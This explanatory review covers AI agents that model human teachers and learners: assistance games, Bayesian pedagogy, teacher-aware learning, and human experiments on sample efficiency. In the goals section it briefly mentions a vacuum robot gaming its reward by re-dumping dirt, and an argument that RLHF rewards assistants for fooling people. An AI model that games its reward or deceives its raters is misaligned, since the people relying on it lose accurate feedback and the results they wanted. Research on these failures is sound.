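# AI agents that model human teachers and learners: effects on sample efficiency, explainability, reliability and computing cost

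## What does it mean for an AI agent to model a human teacher or learner?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as playing a song or moving a robot's arm to fetch a cup. Most agents learn part of what they need from people, who answer their questions, rate their output, show them how to do a task or stop them halfway through one. An agent's user model is the part that represents how a person behaves. It may be as simple as a running count of what the person clicked, or it may represent the person's goals, plans and habitual errors. Cognitive scientists call the human ability to attribute mental states to others theory of mind, and much of the research on richer user models tries to give machines a computational version of it.

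Suppose a music service plays a song and asks a listener "Do you like this?", and she answers "no". The service can record that she dislikes the song, or it can consider why she might have said no. She may dislike the song, or it may be a guilty pleasure and she expects a "yes" to fill the next hour with similar songs. In the second case, her answer also depends on what she wants from the service and what she expects it to do next.

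People do try to steer algorithms that learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 participants a custom music player and told different groups different things about how it learned. Those told that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported steering the services they use at home, some by ignoring content they enjoyed. The button presses were observed directly, unlike these self-reports. Neither result shows that people steer skilfully or in a way an agent could decode.

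### Four levels of user model

Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland sorted user models into four levels by how much agency the system attributes to the person (*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, 2019).

| Level | What the agent assumes about the person | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her behaviour follows a fixed pattern | A pedestrian crossing allows every walker the same number of seconds |
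| 2 | She reacts passively, and her reactions reveal a profile | A streaming service builds a picture of a viewer's taste from her ratings |
| 3 | She plans, and the system she uses does not adapt to her | A navigation app infers from a driver's turns that she is heading for the airport |
| 4 | She plans, and expects the system to adapt to what she does | A music service allows for the chance that a listener is withholding a "like" from a song she enjoys |

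Even a detailed psychological simulation is a level 1 model if its designers fix it in advance and it learns nothing about the individual user. The largest step is from level 3 to level 4. Unlike a road network, which stays the same whatever route a driver chooses, a recommender changes its suggestions in response to the user's choices. A user who knows this plans around it, so the agent's model of the user must include the user's model of the agent.

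Other papers number the levels differently. In *Modeling needs user modeling*, Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) count from 0 to 3, starting with the passive user and in effect splitting the top level in two. In *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) put people and agents on a single scale, with people at the odd levels and agents at the even ones.

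### From an answer to a belief

Agents that reason about a person's motives usually do it with Bayes' rule. Let θ (theta) stand for whatever the agent does not know about her, such as whether she likes the song, and let *a* stand for what she does. Then

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the agent's belief before she acts. P(*a* | θ), the likelihood, is how probable her action would be if θ were true. The agent multiplies the two and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1, which gives its new belief. The likelihood is the user model, so an agent with a different model of the person would draw a different conclusion from the same "no".

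The likelihood needs a formula for how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice, which makes better options more probable without assuming that people always take the best:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all options

At β (beta) = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing perfectly. If β is 2, and an honest answer is worth 1 to the listener and a dishonest one 0, she answers honestly with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%. If the service initially gave a 50% chance that she likes the song, her "no" lowers that to 12%.

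Suppose the service instead models her as looking one step ahead. If she likes the song, a "yes" still gains her 1 for honesty but loses her 1 through unwanted repetition. Both answers are then worth 0, so the model predicts that she says "no" half the time. Its prediction for songs she dislikes is unchanged, at 88%. After the same "no", the probability that she likes the song is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.88), or 36%. This estimate differs from the earlier one only because the user model changed. The richer model is not necessarily better, since 36% is the wrong estimate if this listener never looks ahead.

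With two options, the formula depends only on β times the difference in value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes language models to people's preferences between pairs of outputs, uses this form. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically hold β constant, which treats human error as uniform random noise, but people often err in the same direction. For example, after reading that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice, most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No positive β can reproduce this majority error, because the formula always gives the better of two options more than half the probability.

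The formula also applies when nobody has asked a question. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, many of them unspoken. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that she thought stopping was better than what it was about to do. The agent has to assume what the unspoken options were, and if it assumes the wrong ones, it will draw the wrong inference.

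### Goals, games and hidden information

The values in these formulas come from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so defines what a person or agent is trying to achieve. A reward function written by hand is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely.

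Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour instead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the example of an expert's routes through a city to show how this differs from copying. A program that copies the expert learns which turn the expert took at each junction, while one that recovers the reward function learns what made the routes good and can use that knowledge on streets the expert never drove. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many reward functions can yield the same behaviour. For example, a driver who takes the coast road may love the view or hate the motorway. Level 4 adds another ambiguity, because a person may reach for an object either because she wants it or, as Çelikok and colleagues observe, because she thinks reaching will prompt the AI to help with something else.

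Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful robots. First, a robot that adopts the preferences of a person who wants coffee in the morning will want coffee for itself, though this is easy to fix. Second, and more fundamentally, the method assumes that the robot is observing an expert who does the task efficiently, as if alone. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

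Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a person and an agent. It has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, which here encodes the person's goal. Both players receive this reward, but only the person knows θ. She therefore gains when the agent learns what she wants, which gives her a reason to teach it. In RLHF, by contrast, she supplies ratings from outside the task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that this rewards an assistant for fooling her, whereas an assistance game scores it on her true goal rather than her feedback.

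In an assistance game, the agent must act without being able to observe the person's goal. The standard model for problems with hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain it with the classic tiger problem. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and the agent can either open a door or listen. In their version, listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. If the agent starts with even odds and hears a growl from the left, it becomes 85% confident that the tiger is there, and a second growl from the left raises this to 97%. A good policy listens until opening a door is worth the risk. In an assistance game, the person's goal corresponds to the tiger's location, and her behaviour corresponds to the growls. Hadfield-Menell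 and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies for the person and the agent reduces to solving one POMDP. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals, so a thousand world states and ten goals give 10,000 hidden states.

### Models inside models

Her behaviour, however, unlike a growl, may depend on what she expects the agent to make of it. This is the territory of "I think that you think". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, lay it out as a ladder of four hypothetical players:

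- H0 is a person who acts only to do the task well, a *literal human*.
- R1 is a robot that interprets her as H0, a *literal agent*.
- H2 is a person who works out how R1 would respond to each of her possible actions, and favours those that lead it to help her best. She is a *pedagogic human*.
- R3 is a robot that interprets her as H2, a *teacher-aware agent*.

Each player on the ladder models the one before. To compute how probable an action is for H2, R3 must simulate R1's Bayesian update, which requires H0's choice probabilities. In the music example, the service that arrived at 12% was R1, and the one that arrived at 36% reasoned roughly as R3 does.

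The ladder could logically continue past R3, but evidence about people suggests that much higher rungs would be wasted. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people in laboratory games tend to use one or two steps of reasoning about others, even with ample time and writing materials. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) puts the range at one to three steps, and adds that the limit applies to reasoning on the spot in unfamiliar situations. Between people who share a convention, a hint may convey more than such short reasoning would predict.

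### Agents that learn and agents that teach

The agent can also be the teacher and the person the learner. An AI tutor needs a model of what its pupil already knows, and an agent that explains a decision is teaching the user about itself. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the fewest examples that will bring a given learner to a target. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a person teaching an algorithm. They modelled the person as a teacher who plans her answers to the algorithm's questions, gave the algorithm that model, and tested it in a small word-guessing study.

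A person can be both teacher and learner in a single exchange. Keurulainen and colleagues imagine a car-shopping website that shows a shopper two cars at a time and has her pick the one that suits her better. The site learns her preferences from her answers, and she can infer from its questions what it has learned. If every pair consists of cheap used cars, she can guess that the site has classed her as a bargain hunter and choose answers that correct it. An agent that models how she makes these guesses could select questions partly to show her its current estimate of her preferences, so modelling her would also make the agent easier to understand.

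### Four claims and how to measure them

An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples, answers or demonstrations to reach a given level of performance. Researchers compare scores after a fixed number of questions, or count the questions needed to reach a fixed score. Peltola and colleagues tracked how often their system would correctly rank two random words by relevance over 30 questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, counted the building actions left for the person to do. Researchers can compare counts only for the same kind of input, because a demonstration usually carries more information than a choice between two options and takes more effort to give.

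To measure explainability, researchers test how well people can predict what an agent will do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants saw a yes/no question and a language model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanation is scored by how much it improves the accuracy of these predictions. The improvement depends on who is predicting. When language models acted as judges, it averaged about 0.31 for a weaker judge and 0.15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. Using language models in place of people creates another problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that such judges scored above 0.7 on several datasets without any explanation or examples of how the model they were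 judging behaved, apparently largely by solving the task themselves.

Reliability means how well the agent performs with real and varied people. Tests with a simulated user who follows the formula the agent assumes cannot reveal misspecification, a mismatch between the agent's model of a person and how that person behaves. One way to test for it is to create a mismatch on purpose. Peltola and colleagues did this by pairing an agent that expected planned answers with a simulated teacher who did not plan. Trials with people are a stronger test, although theirs had ten participants, all university students and researchers.

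Computing cost is the time or the number of calculations an agent needs to interpret an action and choose its own. Nesting increases it. Çelikok and colleagues note that an agent modeling a person who plans several steps ahead must solve her planning problem every time it evaluates the likelihood of her action. If there are 100 possible next questions and she looks three questions ahead, an exact calculation covers a million sequences for each answer she might give.

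## Why should modelling the teacher reduce the number of examples needed?

A person who teaches by example chooses which examples to show. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two sets of even numbers: 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202. A random draw from a fixed list, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to produce either set. The second is much better for teaching, because a beginner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2. A good example fits the concept and rules out other concepts the learner might have in mind.

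An agent that knows it has a teacher can reverse this reasoning to infer what she meant from the examples she chose. If she had meant the number 2, she would not have shown 18, and if she had meant all the even numbers, she would not have shown 2 three times. The agent therefore also learns from what she could have shown but did not. A literal agent misses this information because it does not treat the examples as chosen to teach.

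### Choosing well and reading the choice

A good teacher reduces the number of examples needed even when the agent has no model of her. Suppose the agent must find a cut-off among 1,000 positions. If it chooses its own yes/no questions, it can't predict the answers, so the best it can do is halve the remaining possibilities each time, which takes about ten questions. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) expresses this limit as one bit of information per answer on average, and shows that it does not apply to a teacher who knows the target. She can show the agent the positions on either side of the cut-off, so it needs only two examples.

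A small example in *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) shows a further saving from the user model. The cut-off is 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below it are labelled negative, and the rest are labelled positive. The teacher shows one negative and one positive example, chosen from three pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 0 and 3. The pair 0 and 1 fits only a cut-off of 1. The pair 0 and 2 fits cut-offs of 1 and 2, and the pair 0 and 3 fits all three.

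The teacher always picks the best available pair. A literal agent that guesses evenly among the cut-offs that fit is right every time when the cut-off is 1, half the time when it is 2 and a third of the time when it is 3, or 61% on average. An agent that knows how the teacher picks is right every time. If it sees 0 and 2, it can rule out a cut-off of 1, because she would have shown 0 and 1 for that. Both agents have the same teacher and see the same examples, so the whole improvement from 61% to 100% comes from the user model.

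### Beliefs about choices, and choices about beliefs

The cognitive scientists Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths turned this reasoning into a pair of equations, which Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, summarise. Let θ again stand for what the agent does not know, here the concept, and let *d* be the example that the person shows:

P_agent(θ | *d*) ∝ P_person(*d* | θ) × P(θ)

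P_person(*d* | θ) ∝ P_agent(θ | *d*)^α

The first line is Bayes' rule, with the person's choice probabilities as the likelihood. In the second line, the person favours examples that would lead the agent to believe the truth. The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly she favours them. At 0 she picks at random, at 1 she picks each example with probability proportional to the belief in the truth it would produce, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the best example. Each line uses the other's result, so the calculation starts from a simple guess and alternates between them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) attribute the first belief to the literal agent, the choices that follow to the pedagogic human, and the next belief to the teacher-aware agent.

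Suppose the concept is either "multiples of four" or "even numbers", both equally likely at the start, and the teacher can show either 4 or 2. The number 4 fits both concepts, while 2 fits only "even numbers". The calculation below uses α = 1.

| Round | Agent's belief in "multiples of four" after seeing 4 | Probability that a teacher of "even numbers" shows 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/5 |
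| *k* | 1 − 1/(2*k*) | 1/(2*k* + 1) |

In round 1 the agent only rules out concepts that do not fit, so a 4 leaves it undecided. A teacher of "even numbers" sees that a 4 would bring the agent's belief in her concept to 1/2 and a 2 would bring it to 1. She chooses each number in proportion to that belief, so she shows the 4 a third of the time. A teacher of "multiples of four" can only show the 4. In round 2 the agent compares these two probabilities, 1/3 and 1, and its belief in "multiples of four" after a 4 rises to 3/4. Yang and colleagues, who derived the general formulas in the last row, measure success by the probability that the agent settles on the intended concept, averaged over the concepts. This average is 2/3 in round 1 and 4/5 in round 2, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

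The numbers depend on the starting guess and on α. Shafto and colleagues suggest starting from a teacher who is equally likely to pick any example that fits, which gives beliefs of 2/3 and then 4/5 instead of 1/2 and then 3/4. With the original starting guess and α = 2, the second belief is 5/6.

More rounds help only if the examples already differ in which concepts they fit, because the recursion amplifies existing differences. Suppose the teacher can show only 4 or 8. Both numbers fit both concepts, so the agent's belief stays at 1/2 however long the recursion runs. For tables with as many examples as concepts, Yang and colleagues proved that the recursion leads to perfect communication only if there is exactly one way to assign each concept a different example that fits it. The table above meets this condition because only 4 fits "multiples of four", which leaves 2 for "even numbers".

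This condition fails whenever every example has some chance of appearing under every concept, as with noisy measurements. A single example then cannot identify the concept with certainty, but a series can. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) had the teacher and the learner redo the recursion after each example, starting from the learner's latest belief. They proved that the belief converges on the truth as long as the learner did not rule it out at the start. They also compared this pair with an ordinary Bayesian learner on random tables. The cooperative pair converged faster on average at every size they tried, and for square tables with more than 17 rows it had the faster long-run rate in all 100 million random draws. However, the ordinary learner received examples from a teacher who never adapted to it, so the comparison combines the benefit of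 better examples with the benefit of interpreting them better.

### One answer instead of dozens

Often the agent picks the question and the person can only answer it. Peltola and colleagues studied this case with a multi-armed bandit, a standard learning problem named after slot machines. Each arm pays out with an unknown probability, and the agent must find the arms that pay best. In their version the agent asks about one arm at a time and the teacher answers yes or no. Their teacher-aware agent uses this likelihood:

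P(answer | history, θ) = exp(β × Q(history, answer; θ)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over both answers

The history is every question and answer so far, including the current question. θ describes how good each arm is, which the teacher knows and the agent does not. Q is the answer's value for future learning, measured by how good the arms are that the agent will later ask about if the teacher gives this answer now and answers as well as possible afterwards. The model computes Q on the assumption that she is teaching a literal agent. β is her precision, and as in the Boltzmann-rational formula, a higher value means fewer mistakes.

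If she looks only one question ahead, the quality of the current arm doesn't affect her answer, because the agent has already chosen that arm. She considers only which arm the agent will try next, so her answer may be literally false. Peltola and colleagues give the example of a poor arm close to a very good one. A person who simply reported payouts would probably say "no", but a planning teacher says "yes" to make the agent more likely to try nearby arms.

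Their simplest illustration has two unrelated arms, one better than the other. Suppose one pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the agent knows these figures but not which arm is which. A literal agent treats each of the teacher's answers as a payout. One "yes" about the first arm raises its belief that this arm is better from 50% to 60%. To reach 95%, answers favouring one arm must outnumber those favouring the other by eight, which takes 37 answers on average.

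A near-perfect teacher instead says "yes" whenever the agent asks about the better arm and "no" whenever it asks about the worse one. A teacher-aware agent that knows this can identify the better arm from a single answer, since a "no" about one arm means that the other is better.

The teacher must be closer to perfect when her answer has less effect on the payout. Suppose she has in mind a literal agent that tries each arm with a probability equal to its belief that the arm is better. If the first arm is better, a "yes" about it gives the next try an expected payout of 0.52 and a "no" gives 0.48, a difference of only 0.04. With β = 20, the value that Peltola and colleagues gave their simulated teachers, she picks the better answer 69% of the time. One answer therefore gives the teacher-aware agent 69% confidence, a modest gain on the literal agent's 60%. With β = 100, both figures rise to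 98%. A gain that large requires a teacher who reliably acts on very small differences in value.

### Ordinary actions as signals

People also communicate their goals while doing a task. Wang and colleagues describe a walker who starts at the bottom of a small grid and is heading for the top-left corner. Going left first and going up first are equally quick, but going up would suit someone heading for the top-right corner just as well. If the walker wants an observer to know her goal, she will tend to go left first.

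*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) builds this behaviour into a solution for assistance games. The simulated person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the best result that she and the robot can expect as a team. Q depends on what the robot will believe after seeing her action, so informative actions score higher whenever a better-informed robot would be more useful, and she needs no separate objective for teaching. The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood when it updates its belief. Q and the belief update therefore depend on each other and have to be solved together.

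They tested it in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She waits on her second turn. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so a teacher-aware robot infers that she wants soup and helps to finish it. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe. With four recipes and β = 5, the teacher-aware pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for a literal robot paired with a person who ignored what it was learning. At β = 1 the gap shrank to 29% against 24%, because actions that are mostly noise give little information to either robot. Both players were simulated and each behaved as the other's model assumed, so these figures show what the reasoning can achieve when its assumptions hold.

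### The inference ceiling

Even when the simulated person made no mistakes, the literal robot in the kitchen succeeded only 71% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building task to explain how a literal agent can fail with a perfectly rational person. A person and a robot are building either a low shape or a tall one. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will complete the shape. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person knows which shape she wants. She places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

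Let *b* be the robot's prior belief in the low shape, and suppose that she places her block at the side. A perfectly rational literal human who wants the low shape does this with probability 1. If she wants the tall shape, side and top are equally good first moves, so she does it with probability 1/2. Bayes' rule gives

P(low | side) = *b* × 1 ÷ (*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 1/2) = 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

This is the inference ceiling. It is below 1 for any *b* below 1, and a more rational person could not raise it, because the calculation already assumes she never errs. With a prior of 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33, so the robot still rates the tall shape as more likely, places its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing her own block on top would not help, because that fits only the tall shape. For any prior below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape has no move that gets it built.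 With any two goals, if *k* actions are optimal for the true goal and *m* for the other, an action that is optimal for both multiplies the odds on the true goal by *m*/*k*, which leaves the robot's belief unchanged when *m* and *k* are equal.

The ladder from H0 to R3 removes the ceiling. H0 and R1 are the literal pair in the calculation above, except that R1 is now Boltzmann-rational and sometimes picks the response that it thinks worse. H2, the pedagogic human, takes this into account when she compares her moves. Each correctly placed block earns the team 1 point and each misplaced block costs it 1. With a prior of 0.2 and R1's β set to 1, H2's moves have these values:

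| What H2 wants | Value of placing at the side | Value of placing on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

If H2 wants the tall shape, she is no longer indifferent between the two moves, because a block on top makes R1 certain of her goal, while a block at the side leaves it in some doubt and more likely to err. Each goal now has its own best move. When R3, the teacher-aware robot, sees a block at the side, it reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have built upwards. As H2's precision grows without limit, R3's belief in the low shape approaches 1, provided it started above 0.

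At realistic levels of precision, the gain depends heavily on the settings. The formulas put R3's belief in the low shape at 95% when H2's β is 10 and 71% when it is 5. Both are enough for R3 to place the last block correctly. However, H2 prefers the top only because R1 sometimes errs. If R1's β is 5 instead of 1, R1 rarely errs, and the two moves are worth almost the same to someone who wants the tall shape. R3's belief in the low shape is then 33% even when H2's β is 10, which is no better than the literal robot's. The proof covers a person who acts on any advantage, however small, but real people may not notice one this small.

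Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game "action-separable" if a single round of this reasoning is enough. In such a game, every possible goal has best moves for H2 that are not best for any other goal, and with these moves the team does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. For perfectly rational players, H2 and R3 are then an optimal pair for the whole game, and further levels such as H4 and R5 would not improve the result. The block-building game is action-separable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the games that are not action-separable because one move is H2's best for two goals.

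### When the possibilities cannot be listed

All these examples have a short list of goals or concepts. A neural network's parameters can take any value, so no table can list every possible setting. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) had already designed a teacher for such learners. The learner improves by gradient descent: it computes how its error on an example would change with each parameter (the gradient) and takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. At each round the teacher shows the example whose step would bring the parameters closest to the target. This favours examples that are currently easy for the learner but still move it towards the target. The learner does not take into account that a teacher chose the examples.

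Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, gave the learner a model of this teacher. At each round the teacher picks one example from a random batch of 20, and the learner sees the whole batch and which example she picked. Write ν (nu) for the learner's parameters, η (eta) for its step size and *g* for the gradient on an example. The update is

new ν = old ν − η × *g*(chosen) − 2βη² × (*g*(chosen) − average *g*)

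The first correction is ordinary learning from the chosen example. The second compares that example with a weighted average of the batch, in which each example's weight is the probability that the teacher would have chosen it, according to the learner's model of her. If the chosen example would push a parameter up by 3 units and the average would push it up by 1, the learner infers that the teacher wanted a larger increase and moves the parameter up further. If β is 0, the learner assumes that she chose at random, and the update reduces to ordinary gradient descent.

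Yuan and colleagues proved that each step brings this learner at least as close to the target as a literal learner's step would if three conditions hold. The learner's own estimate must rank the chosen example as the most helpful in the batch, this example must move the learner closer to the target than the runner-up would, and β must be large enough. A second result extends the guarantee to the whole course of learning, up to a small error, if the batches cover the data well and the error measure is well behaved. The proof makes β so large that the additional correction shrinks towards zero, so it shows that the correction does no harm under these conditions but doesn't establish how much faster the learner will be.

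The evidence for a speed-up comes from experiments by Yuan and colleagues on small linear models, the final layer of image classifiers, a program that simplifies equations, and inverse reinforcement learning in a grid. Literal learners did only slightly better with a helpful teacher than with random examples. The teacher-aware learner did much better and converged within 2,000 steps, when the literal learners had made only limited progress on most tasks. It outperformed them even when it could compare the chosen example with just one other from the batch. Access to more data does not explain this, since a learner that used all 20 examples at every step did about as well as one that used a single random example. In these tasks, most of the saving came from the learner interpreting the teacher's choice of examples, with little due to the choice itself.

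Student volunteers also taught the learners the layout of good and bad tiles on 5 × 5 maps. At each step, the volunteers saw ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile, and picked the one they thought most helpful. The teacher-aware learner improved more than the literal one on all five maps, though less than with the machine teacher that its model described.

### What the argument needs

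The saving disappears if the person is not teaching. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that picked at random, their teacher-aware learner gained nothing, because it treated random choices as informative. The result is worse in the two-arm example. If the person only reports payouts, 40% of her answers point to the wrong arm, and any one of those answers makes an agent that assumes a near-perfect teacher certain of the wrong arm. For similar reasons, Milli and Dragan argue that a literal agent is safer when nobody knows whether the person is teaching.

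The agent also has to know the teacher's rule for teaching, though the rule need not be a helpful one. Yuan and colleagues tested a teacher that always picked the least useful example, and a learner that knew this still learned well by reversing the sign of β. Assuming the wrong rule is a greater risk than having an unhelpful teacher. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how systems learn from people's corrections to images, warns that a mismatch between the assumed and actual ways of teaching can remove the benefit. Two sensible parties can also settle on different rules. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Matching the colours is the obvious code, but the opposite code works equally well if both sides expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by starting the ladder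 from the literal human, so that both players reason from the same behaviour.

Finally, the agent and the person must agree on what the agent believes and what the person could have done. An ordinary Bayesian learner reaches the truth from any starting belief that does not exclude it. But in Wang and colleagues' simulations, a cooperative learner sometimes became certain of a wrong hypothesis when its starting belief differed from the one its teacher assumed, and the risk grew roughly in line with the difference. The teacher and learner can describe the examples differently, as in Yuan and colleagues' work, where they used different features for the same images, but they must agree on which examples the teacher could have shown. If a teacher of "even numbers" never thought of showing a 2, the agent can infer from her 4 only that the concept includes 4.

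## How much faster do agents learn when people teach them?

People act differently when they know that someone will learn from them, and agents learn more from this behavior even without a model of the user. The evidence that a user model helps further is strong in simulation but weaker with people. Two of the main experiments with people had only ten and twelve participants.

Separating the gain from a person's teaching from the gain from an agent's expecting to be taught requires four conditions. The person either teaches or simply does the task, and the agent either expects teaching or does not. Simulations can run all four conditions, but most experiments with people vary only the person's behavior or only the agent's expectation.

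### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (2016) varied the human's task in two online experiments with 60 people each. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three symbols, one of which marked a reward. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them a bonus for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where it was and based the bonus on how well the partner then did.

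As in the earlier grid example, some routes to two of the goals signalled the goal more clearly than others. People showing the way took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task, even though reaching the goal would reveal its location anyway. Ho and colleagues had predicted this difference from a model of teaching. Their model did not predict that people showing the way to the third goal would swerve more often than people doing the task, so participants also used signals that the model did not include.

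The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and participants played all eight combinations. The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group learned that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. They walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back to tiles they had already visited (1.38 times on average, against 0.10 in the doing group). Both groups won about the same number of points, so teaching barely lowered participants' scores. People may teach less when a detour takes real time or effort.

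Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is only doing the task. It recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from the showing group's routes. The algorithm had no model of a teacher, so the whole gain came from better human teaching. Milli and Dragan later used the same demonstrations to test agents that do model a teacher.

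### Teaching an unfamiliar learner

*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, also tested human teaching without a user model. Its 800 participants each had eight clicks per map to teach an algorithm the borders between three coloured regions. Each click gave the algorithm the colour of that point, and the screen then showed where the algorithm would draw the borders. Half the participants taught a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which gives every point the colour of the closest click. The others taught a decision tree, which divides the map with a series of if-then rules.

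With both algorithms, people's clicks produced better maps than random clicks. Practice helped mainly with the nearest-neighbour algorithm. With that algorithm, when the screen also marked their earlier clicks, people beat random clicks from the second of twelve maps onwards, and their lead grew. Without the marks, they reliably did so only from the seventh map. With the decision tree and the marks, people were ahead from the start but did not improve. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the clicks correspond directly to how the nearest-neighbour algorithm works, while their link to a tree's rules is harder to see.

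*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) notes that people teach simple concepts to one another almost optimally, but cites an experiment in which they could not teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a path across a 3 × 3 grid. How well people teach therefore depends partly on whether they can work out how the learner learns.

### All four pairings in simulation

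Peltola and colleagues simulated both the teacher and the learner. In each of 100 runs, they drew 100 words from a set of 10,000 and picked one as the target. The learner asked 30 questions about which words were relevant to the target. A naive teacher was more likely to answer "yes" the more relevant the word was. A planning teacher looked one question ahead and favoured the answer that would steer the learner towards relevant words. The learner assumed a naive teacher, assumed a planning teacher, or used a mixture model that allowed for both.

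| | Learner expects a naive teacher | Learner expects a planning teacher | Learner allows for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher | Baseline | Much worse than baseline | About the same as baseline |
| Planning teacher | Much better than baseline | Best | About as good as the best |

Differences within the first column show the gain from better teaching alone. With a planning teacher, the difference between the first and second columns shows the gain from the user model alone. Both gains were clear, and the pattern held on two other datasets, one of wines and one of leaves. In a version where more words were relevant, planned answers helped the naive learner less, because it already learned more from ordinary answers. A planning teacher paired with a learner that expected one still did considerably better than the baseline. Performance improved further when both sides planned three or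 four questions ahead, but fell when the teacher made many mistakes.

The mixture model guards against the loss that occurs when a learner expects planning and the teacher does not plan. It gives the planning model a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

P(answer | θ, *w*) = (1 − *w*) × P_naive(answer | θ) + *w* × P_planning(answer | θ)

The learner starts by treating every value of *w* as equally likely, and updates its beliefs about *w* and θ together. In the earlier two-arm example, a "yes" about the first arm raises the learner's belief that this arm is better to 80%. That is midway between the literal agent's 60% and the near-certainty of an agent that expects a near-perfect teacher. If the teacher then says "no" about the same arm, the belief returns to 50%. A near-perfect planner would not have given both answers, so the learner's average estimate of *w* falls from 0.50 to 0.36, and it relies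 less on the planning model when interpreting the teacher's next answer.

### Ten people and twenty words

Peltola and colleagues then tested the mixture model with ten university students and researchers. Participants saw a target word and typed yes or no when the system asked whether other words were relevant to it. Each of 20 words served as the target in turn, with 15 questions per round. Everyone used both a system with the naive model and one with the mixture model, without knowing which was which.

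The system with the mixture model consistently asked about more relevant words, and the difference was significant (p < 0.01) after 12 questions. Because the same people used both systems with the same instructions, most of this gain probably came from the agent's model. Some may have come from better teaching, since the two systems soon asked different questions and gave people different chances to help.

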